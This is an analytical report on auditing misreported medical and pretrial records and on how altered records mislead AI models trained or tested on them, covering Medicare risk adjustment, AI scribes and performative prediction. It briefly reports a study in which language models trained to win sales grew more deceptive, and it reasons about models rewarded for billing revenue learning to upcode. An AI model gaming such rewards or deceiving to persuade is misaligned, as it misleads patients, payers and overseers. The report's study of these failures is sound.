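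Anomaly detection does better when a record breaks a physical limit, because the record is then impossible no matter how other doctors behave. Shekhar and colleagues mention earlier work that found overbilling by adding up the hours doctors would have needed to provide the services they billed. A record that lists a liver donor as a 300-pound toddler is the same sort of evidence.

### Edit logs

The methods based on patterns in claims can't show which diagnosis is false or when someone changed it. An edit log can help with the timing because it records each value a person enters, along with their name, the time, and ideally what was on the screen.

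The Virginia pretrial officer changed answers to see what score they would produce, but the finished form would look ordinary. An edit log would show that the officer entered "employed," got a score, changed the answer to "unemployed," and got a new score. It would also show whether a doctor accepted a suggested diagnosis within a second of seeing it or, as Kaiser's doctors allegedly did, added one to a note a year after the visit.

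A late change can be an honest correction, so auditors need to compare how often officers reopen forms near a cutoff and far from one. Suppose officers reopen 12 percent of forms that score within a point of a cutoff and 2 percent of those that score far from any. Typing errors should be about equally common in both groups, so most of the difference probably comes from officers reacting to the recommendation. Those changes may still be corrections, because officers may check borderline cases more carefully when more depends on them, and the log doesn't show whether the first or second answer was right.

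People who know the scoring rule well, like Wisconsin's experienced caseworkers, can also enter answers that produce the score they want on the first try. Software that hides the score until the officer signs the form would stop officers from testing different answers, but it would not stop someone who has memorized the points.

### A second person who doesn't know the price

In blind re-recording, a second person records the same facts without seeing the original entry or knowing what depends on it. A coder who works from the same notes can find coding errors but will repeat any mistake the doctor made in them. Checking the notes themselves requires someone to examine the patient, weigh the newborn or interview the defendant again.

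Two honest people often disagree, so the total number of disagreements is weaker evidence of altered records than their direction. Suppose a second doctor examines 200 patients. In 30 cases the original record contains a diagnosis that raises payment and the second doctor does not find it. In 10 cases the second doctor finds such a diagnosis and the record lacks it. If honest disagreements went both ways equally often, they would account for about 10 of the 30 cases, and the other 20 would need another explanation.

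The original doctors may have recorded more diagnoses than the second doctor because they are more thorough or know their patients better. To test this, the auditor can make the same comparison for diagnoses that don't pay. If the original doctors recorded more of those too, thoroughness is the likelier explanation. If they recorded more only of the diagnoses that pay, the money probably influenced what they looked for or wrote down.

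Re-recording by a second doctor is one of the few methods that can confirm that records have become more complete, because the second doctor can verify that an added diagnosis is true. It also finds true diagnoses that the record omits. But it is expensive and has to happen soon, before a newborn loses weight or a patient recovers from anemia. If both doctors learned the same overly broad definition of a disease, they will agree on wrong diagnoses.

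### Random or targeted

Auditors can choose files at random or choose those that look risky. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files look risky. Sixty of those contain a false entry, and so do 45 of the other 900. An auditor who checks 50 files at random will find about 5 false entries, while one who checks 50 risky files will find about 30.

The targeted audit has a failure rate of 60 percent, but the true rate for all 1,000 files is 10.5 percent. Quoting the first figure as the general rate overstates it almost sixfold. The failure rate from CMS's targeted audits of nursing homes can't be used as a general rate either.

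Auditors who want to find false entries and also estimate how common they are can sample both risky files and the rest, then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose there are 100 risky files and 900 others, and the auditors check 40 from each group. If they find false entries in 24 of the risky files and 2 of the others, the rates are 60 and 5 percent. The estimate for all 1,000 files is then (100 × 0.60 + 900 × 0.05) ÷ 1,000, or 10.5 percent. This estimate is rough because the second group's rate is based on only 2 false entries, so the auditors may want to check more files in that group.

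Auditors also need some random checks to discover new forms of misreporting. Shekhar and colleagues chose not to train their model on past fraud cases, because investigators don't choose cases at random and a model trained on them would mostly repeat their past choices. Insurers can also learn what attracts auditors. If audits always focus on malnutrition, an insurer that wants to exaggerate will choose a different diagnosis.

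CMS used to select contracts for audit by signs of risk. It now intends to audit all of them, but it still has to choose which members to audit within each contract.

### What repayment deters

Audits can also deter false entries. Suppose an insurer adds a false diagnosis worth $1,968 to one member's record in a contract with 50,000 members, and CMS samples 200 of them. The sample has a 0.4 percent chance of including that member, so if CMS doesn't extrapolate from the sample, the insurer can expect to repay about $8 on average.

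With extrapolation, the insurer can expect to repay the full $1,968 if CMS audits the contract and the chart doesn't support the diagnosis. Even then, it only gives back what it gained, after keeping the money for several years. To deter an insurer that thinks only about money, the amount it pays when caught must exceed the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If CMS chose 60 of 550 contracts at random and always caught the false diagnosis, the insurer would have to pay more than nine times what it gained.

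Zapzalka and colleagues describe a group of theoretical studies that design better audit policies. In these models, the auditor announces the policy in advance, checks a limited number of cases and penalizes anyone whose report was false. The models assume that an audit reveals the truth, but a chart audit reveals only whether the paperwork supports the code. More chart audits therefore make it riskier to report a diagnosis without documentation, but not riskier to document a false one. Insurers may respond with more accurate diagnoses or with better paperwork.

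The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Fear of prosecution made no clear difference in Wynia's survey, and the stricter standard of proof for drug weights only partly reduced the bunching at 280 grams. More than half of the hospitals named in Department of Justice press releases appeared in more than one release, so getting caught evidently did not always end the problem, though some releases may concern the same case.

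Penalties have also been small compared with the money involved. According to The Health Lawyer, insurers had paid nearly $1 billion since 2010 to settle claims that they submitted false information. MedPAC's estimate of payments for extra coding in 2026 alone is more than 20 times that, although much of that coding may be accurate.

Whistleblowers may deter more than auditors do. Shekhar and colleagues cite research by Leder-Luis and by Howard that found strong deterrent effects from whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act. A nurse or coder may know that a diagnosis is false even when the chart looks perfect, so false paperwork protects less reliably against them. CMS's November 2026 proposal would also require Medicare Advantage insurers to report providers they suspect of fraud, according to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*. But insurers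 may be less eager to report a doctor whose false diagnoses raise the payments they receive.

Deterrence is hard to measure with chart audits alone. If the failure rate falls from 10 to 5 percent after CMS expands the audits, doctors may be making fewer false diagnoses or documenting them better. Examining a random sample of patients before and after the expansion would help distinguish between these explanations.

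### The audits compared

The table includes three comparisons from earlier cases: searching for bunching at a threshold, checking caseworkers' forms against their notes, and using county averages, as Geruso and Layton did.

| Audit | More complete recording | Genuine change | Misreporting | Data needed | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart audit | Accepts it if the chart supports it | Accepts it if the chart supports it | Finds codes the chart doesn't support | Medical charts | False diagnoses that a doctor documented |
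| Comparing insurers on the same patients | Counts it as gaming | May count it as gaming | Ranks insurers but gives no rate | Patient characteristics and diagnoses from several insurers | Practices all insurers share; hidden differences in health |
| Comparing expected and observed deaths | Ignores it if the added cases are as severe as usual | Ignores it if the disease stays equally deadly | Estimates a rate | Honest comparison records and deaths | Mild cases; diseases that rarely kill |
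| Anomaly detection | May flag it | May flag it | Finds it only if it looks unusual | Many records from similar institutions | Common practices and plausible false entries |
| Bunching at a threshold | Can't separate it without other evidence | Can't separate it without other evidence | Can reveal it in the overall pattern | Many exact values around a cutoff | Rules without a cutoff; individual entries |
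| Form against notes | Can reveal what one record omits | Can mistake it for an error if the records have different dates | Can reveal a contradiction | Two records of the same case | Errors that appear in both |
| County averages | Counts it as extra coding | Excludes it only if real illness doesn't rise with private enrollment | Counts it as extra coding | Risk scores and enrollment by county | Whether any diagnosis is true |
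| Edit log | Shows when someone added the entry | Shows when someone updated the entry | Shows suspicious timing | Every saved version of a record | False answers entered the first time |
| Blind re-recording from the person | Can confirm that an addition is true | Confirms the current facts but not their cause | Finds entries that a second person can't confirm | A prompt second examination or interview | Facts that have since changed; shared wrong definitions |

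## What altered records do to AI trained or checked on them

Auditors often find a false entry years after someone made it, and by then developers may have trained or tested a model on it. True entries can also cause problems if they change what a diagnosis in the file usually means.

### A diagnosis that means less than it did

Suppose that 30 percent of patients with a certain disease return to the hospital within a year, compared with 10 percent of similar patients without it. A model trained on accurate records correctly gives patients recorded with the disease a 30 percent risk. Then recording the disease starts to bring in more money, and a quarter of new entries are false. Of the next 1,000 patients recorded with the disease, 750 have it, and 225 of them return. The other 250 don't have it, and 25 of them return. In total, 250 patients return, or 25 percent, but the model still predicts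 300.

Retraining on the new records would correct the total but not the individual predictions. The new model would give everyone with the diagnosis a 25 percent risk, which is too low for the 750 truly sick patients and far too high for the other 250. If the hospital sends a nurse to the home of anyone with a predicted risk above 28 percent, the truly sick patients would lose their visits.

Someone who monitors only the average can't tell why it fell. Even if every entry were true, it could have fallen to 25 percent because better treatment cut the risk, or because the extra 250 patients had the disease too mildly to add any risk. Retraining is the right response to better treatment, but mild cases need their own category, and false entries need to be removed from the data.

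Medicare Advantage is the best-documented real case of a model that overpredicts costs because recording changed. CMS sets the model's weights using records from traditional Medicare, but Medicare Advantage insurers record more diagnoses per patient. MedPAC found that this makes their patients' risk scores too high, which happens regardless of how many of the extra diagnoses are false.

### Learning who writes what

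Accurate inputs don't help much when the altered entry is the outcome the model learns to predict. For example, two nursing homes might each have 100 residents, two of them with schizophrenia. The second home also falsely records the diagnosis for 15 residents with dementia who take antipsychotics. A model trained on both homes' files to find undiagnosed schizophrenia would learn that an antipsychotic prescription is a strong sign of it. In a third home, it would suggest the diagnosis for residents with dementia who take antipsychotics. Some of the homes in the inspectors' reports had software that used a fixed rule to suggest the diagnosis, and a trained model could end up giving the same prompt without anyone having written the rule.

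Chang and colleagues' method for ranking insurers depends on a model learning each insurer's recording habits. A clinical model trained on the same data without the insurer's name learns a blend of those habits, and its developer has no easy way to see them.

Records reflect staff behavior even when nobody misreports. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival better than the result did. A blood test at three in the morning usually means that a doctor was worried. If the hospital started ordering that test automatically every night, the recorded times would still be correct, but they would no longer show which patients worried a doctor, and a model that relied on them would predict less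 accurately.

### Testing against the same records

Developers usually test a model on records they held back from training. If those records contain the same false entries, the model scores higher when it reproduces them.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and the records correctly list all of them. A model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom have it. Later, staff add the diagnosis to the records of 50 patients who don't have the disease but take a drug associated with it. The developer retrains the model, which now flags 150 patients: 80 with the disease, the 50 with false entries, and 20 others.

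| | Before the false entries | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 150 |
| Flags that match the records | 80% | 87% |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 80% | 53% |

The developer sees only the middle row and concludes that the model has improved.

A high test score also can't show how people will respond once the model affects their income. Franklin is a machine-learning model built to replace Medicare's payment formula. Researchers trained it on a fifth of traditional Medicare's 2018 claims and tested it on 2019 costs. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, Franklin explained 44 percent of the variation in patients' costs, compared with 15 percent for the current formula. Simulations suggested it could reduce overpayments by $750 million to $3.25 billion a year.

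These results fairly measure Franklin's performance when doctors have little reason to add diagnoses. Insurers would have a strong incentive to learn which combinations of codes raise its predictions. Daniel Shenfeld, the study's first author, acknowledges that Franklin can be gamed and that Medicare would still need ways to detect upcoding.

Even spending is not a fully independent check on a model, because coding affects it. A hospital that habitually adds complications receives more for each stay. If its patients come back the next year, their earlier codes will predict high spending, partly because the same hospital is coding them again. A model could score well by learning this pattern, even though the patients are no sicker than others.

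### Predictions and drafts that return as data

An AI scribe can put its own mistakes into the notes that train its successor. Suppose a tool adds an illness the patient doesn't have to 20 of every 1,000 drafts, and doctors catch half of these errors. Ten of every 1,000 signed notes then contain a false illness. A developer who trains the next version on signed notes will treat those ten as correct because a doctor approved them. Some scribes also draw on earlier notes, so the false illness may return even sooner, in the draft for the patient's next visit, now supported by a note a doctor signed.

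Nobody knows how common this is, and a developer can't find the mistakes if the tool keeps no recording. In a study by Aslim and colleagues, physicians left most of the generated text unchanged, so a training set made of such notes would be mostly machine-written.

The best-known experiment on this kind of training used general rather than medical text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. Unusual content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly poor text. Keeping a tenth of the original human-written data greatly reduced the damage. In medical notes, mentions of rare diseases would presumably disappear first. But nobody corrected the text in the experiment, so notes edited by doctors would probably deteriorate more slowly.

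Accurate records can also mislead a retrained model. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40 percent chance of dying, doctors treat them aggressively, and only 20 die. A model retrained on those records gives similar patients a 20 percent risk. Doctors then treat them less aggressively, and the death rate rises again. The treatment really did lower the first patients' risk, and the mistake is to read the outcome as their risk without it.

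Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They held the share of deaths that a model caught at 90 percent. After a single retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9 to 39 percent. The size of the effect in a working hospital, outside the simulation, depends on how often doctors act on the warnings and how well their treatments work. Recording which warnings led to treatment would let a developer account for some of the effect.

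### Writing what pays

Developers of coding software need examples of correct codes, and paid claims are plentiful. But payment shows only that the claim didn't look wrong to the insurer. A model trained on paid claims will learn correct codes along with false ones that insurers usually accept.

Rewarding a model directly for revenue would be worse. Suppose a higher billing level adds $50, and insurers deny it 2 percent of the time when the visit justified it and 10 percent when it didn't. The average reward would be $49 for a justified increase and $45 for an unjustified one, so training would give the model almost no incentive to distinguish them. Removing the average gain from unjustified increases would take a penalty of $450 for each denial. Even without any intent to deceive, if "acute blood loss anemia" earns more than "anemia," training will make the longer phrase more likely wherever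 both would pass.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model to write notes or assign codes for revenue and then compared its output with what happened at the visits. The billing studies of AI scribes are no substitute, because they measure what doctors billed, not what the tools had learned to reward.

The nearest evidence comes from marketing and politics. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The effect may not be the same size in medical notes, which a doctor signs and others can check against the chart, but it could probably arise in the same way.

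### Two theories of records that respond

Computer scientists have tried to design models that account from the start for people altering what they report. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues describe a game with two players. The first publishes a scoring rule. The second sees the rule and, like the insurers in Chang and colleagues' model, reports whatever gives the best result after subtracting the cost of altering the facts. The first player must choose the rule that will be most accurate after the second has responded.

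Suppose a program is meant for patients with a severity score of at least 30. A clinic gains 4 units from each place and loses 1 unit for each false point it reports. Clinics will then exaggerate scores to admit patients who truly score as low as 26. If the program raises the cutoff to 34, clinics will exaggerate enough to reach it only for patients who truly score 30 or more, so the right people get in. But a patient at 31 whose clinic reports honestly is now excluded.

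The remedy also requires knowing what exaggeration costs. Chang and colleagues point out that much of this research assumes the cost is known or the same for everyone. In Medicare, penalties are so rare that the cost is hard to estimate, and a nonprofit insurer may see the risk differently from a for-profit one. Zapzalka and colleagues call such assumptions unrealistic.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, drops the detailed account of motives. It starts from the idea that using a model changes the data. If θ stands for the model and D(θ) for the data that appear once it is in use, its performative risk is

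PR(θ) = average error of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower risk by this measure. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function is suitably smooth and curved.

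A stable model can still rest on false records, as the earlier diagnosis example shows. Suppose the share of false entries is proportional to the weight the model gives the diagnosis. At a weight of 30 percent, a quarter of entries are false and the observed risk is 25 percent. After retraining, the lower weight makes lying less attractive, so the false share drops to 21 percent and the observed risk rises to 25.8 percent. With further retraining, the observed risk settles at about 25.7 percent. The model is now stable and correct on average, but about a fifth of the entries are still false, and it still underestimates the risk of everyone who has the disease. The calculation also assumes that returns to the hospital are recorded honestly.

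### Retraining Medicare on insurers' own data

CMS may soon try something similar on a very large scale if it sets payment weights from insurers' own data. The plan CMS (2025) described would use encounter data, the records of diagnoses, costs and services that Medicare Advantage insurers submit. When commenters recommended the plan again, CMS replied in April 2026 that it would consider it for future models.

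There is a good argument for basing the formula on insurers' data. More than half of eligible people are now in private plans, and a formula based on the rest may not reflect what members of private plans cost. Duke-Margolis' *Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment and Performance Measurement* (2024) attributes fundamental biases in the payments to their reliance on traditional Medicare claims. The institute's *A Vision for Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment*, published in September 2026, describes a system designed around the data and technology of two decades ago. CMS also argued that using insurers' data would remove the need for a separate correction for coding, since the weights would reflect how insurers code.

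Fiedler (2025), an economist at the Brookings Institution, shows in a letter to CMS that this last claim is wrong. Payments depend on comparing private members with people in traditional Medicare, and insurers would still record more diagnoses for the same people. In a simplified version with one diagnosis, and with equally healthy people in both branches, the overpayment per member is

(predicted cost with the diagnosis − predicted cost without it) × (share diagnosed by insurers − share diagnosed in traditional Medicare)

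Suppose traditional Medicare records a diagnosis in 10 percent of people, who cost an average of $20,000, while everyone else averages $8,000. Insurers record it in 20 percent of the same population. The effect of retraining depends on how much the additional 10 percent of people cost.

| | Current weights | Retrained, extra patients cost $8,000 | Retrained, extra patients cost $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
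| Predicted cost with the diagnosis | $20,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| Predicted cost without it | $8,000 | $8,000 | $6,500 |
| Difference | $12,000 | $6,000 | $13,500 |
| Overpayment per member | $1,200 | $600 | $1,350 |

If the extra diagnoses are meaningless, retraining halves the overpayment. If they are real and costly illnesses that traditional Medicare had missed, retraining increases the overpayment even though the records are more accurate, because removing those patients from the undiagnosed group lowers that group's average cost.

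Fiedler thinks the truth lies between these extremes and that only an analysis of the data can show which effect is larger. In this example, retraining helps unless the extra patients cost more than $17,600. Fiedler's formula implies a lower threshold for common diagnoses. If insurers recorded a diagnosis for 60 percent of members, retraining would backfire once the extra patients' costs were 40 percent of the way from the average for members without the diagnosis to the average for members with it.

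Retraining also wouldn't remove an insurer's reason to add codes, because one insurer's extra diagnoses barely change the national weights, and it collects the full weight for each. Insurers that record fewer diagnoses would be paid less for their patients because of the codes their competitors had added.

By law, the minimum 5.9 percent cut for coding applies only until CMS adopts risk adjustment based on insurers' own data. CMS might still make a cut under its general powers, but it would have to defend the size of that cut with its own analysis, possibly in court.

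Insurers' cost data have gaps too. If an insurer pays a medical group the same monthly fee for every patient, its records may not show that sick patients take more work. MedPAC also considers encounter data incomplete. If insurers skimp on care for some patients, weights based on that spending would keep payments for those patients low.

Fiedler (2026), in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, observes that the coding gap has tended to grow when policy stays the same. New weights would therefore need regular updates. Before adopting either set of weights, CMS could calculate both for several past years and publish the resulting payments. This would show whether overpayment rises or falls on existing records, but not how insurers would respond.

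### Training on cleaner records

The simplest remedy is to train on records made before the incentive existed or in a place without it. CMS already does a version of this by using data from traditional Medicare. According to Patil and Schmidt, writing for Georgetown University, the 2027 weights will still be based on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, because CMS dropped its proposed update to give the market more time to adjust.

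Using old records avoids recent coding habits but also leaves out recent treatments and prices. It also doesn't change the entries that the model will score later, so a model with perfect training data can still overpredict, as the one in the first example did.

Developers can also choose inputs that are hard to alter. One proposal, called inferred risk, is to estimate patients' health only from the care they use. Fiedler (2026) warns that insurers would have a reason to encourage whatever services raised the score, which could distort care more than upcoding does. Heart transplant centers' use of balloon pumps suggests this worry is reasonable. Fiedler prefers adding a few carefully chosen services to the diagnoses. CMS has done this with certain prescription drugs in the market for individual and small-business insurance, where it improved predictions modestly.

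Medicare could also reimburse part of any member's costs above a high threshold, so that less money depends on diagnoses. CMS has used this approach in the same market. Insurers and hospitals could exploit it by agreeing on high prices for very expensive patients and low prices for everyone else. To prevent this, Fiedler proposes calculating the costs at traditional Medicare's rates, whatever the insurer paid.

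Knowing where an entry came from makes it possible to treat it differently. CMS, for example, will ignore diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews. Fiedler expects insurers to respond by paying doctors to put the same diagnoses on claims, or by encouraging extra visits. Some of the excluded diagnoses also contain useful information about patients' health, so the formula may become less accurate for those patients.

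Developers of clinical models could use edit logs to mark which entries a doctor typed, which came from a prompt and which someone added months later. They could then train models with and without the doubtful groups and compare the results. For the records discussed here, this is only a proposal.

### An independent yardstick

A model needs to be tested against at least one outcome that the people who write its inputs can't easily influence. For serious diseases, the obvious choice is deaths, which Zapzalka and colleagues used in their estimates of misreporting.

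Surveys can cover some of what deaths miss. Medicare adjusts payments to certain plans for very frail people using a survey that asks members whether they have trouble with everyday activities such as bathing or dressing. CMS collects the answers the same way when it sets the weights and when it pays, which avoids the mismatch that affects diagnoses. But plans complain that few people with dementia respond and that some who do understate their difficulties. They asked CMS to let their staff offer help with the form. CMS refused, saying that help from only some organizations could skew the results. A plan that coached its members would also be hard to catch.

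A blind sample would be the most convincing check. If a second clinician examined 200 randomly chosen patients whose records list the diagnosis from the first example, and about 50 didn't have it, false entries would explain the fall in observed risk better than improved treatment would. The estimate of 25 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The same kind of sample, drawn from everyone the model flagged, would have exposed the problem with the model whose flags matched the records 87 percent of the time but the patients' actual conditions only 53 percent of the time.

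The developer must not train on that sample, and someone has to collect a new one regularly because recording habits keep changing. Blind re-examination is an old idea in medical research, but no published study seems to have used it to track a payment or risk model after its incentives took effect. Cost is the likely reason, though checking 200 patients a year would cost little compared with the sums that a national payment formula distributes.

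### What regulators ask for

Official guidance deals more with monitoring clinical devices than with the records behind payments. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends planning how to monitor the devices after release for changes in their performance and in the data they receive. However, US law excludes software for billing and other administrative work from the definition of a medical device. A medical coding assistant that only prepares claims can therefore fall outside the agency's rules, even if its output is later used to train a clinical model that the agency regulates.

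GAO concluded in July 2026 that policymakers still needed more information about the performance of AI notes and coding before deciding how much oversight was appropriate. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit the chance that biased outputs will influence later inputs. That provision concerns feedback loops that the system itself creates. If a hospital changes its coding because of a new payment rule, the developer would have to catch the change under the law's broader data-quality requirements.
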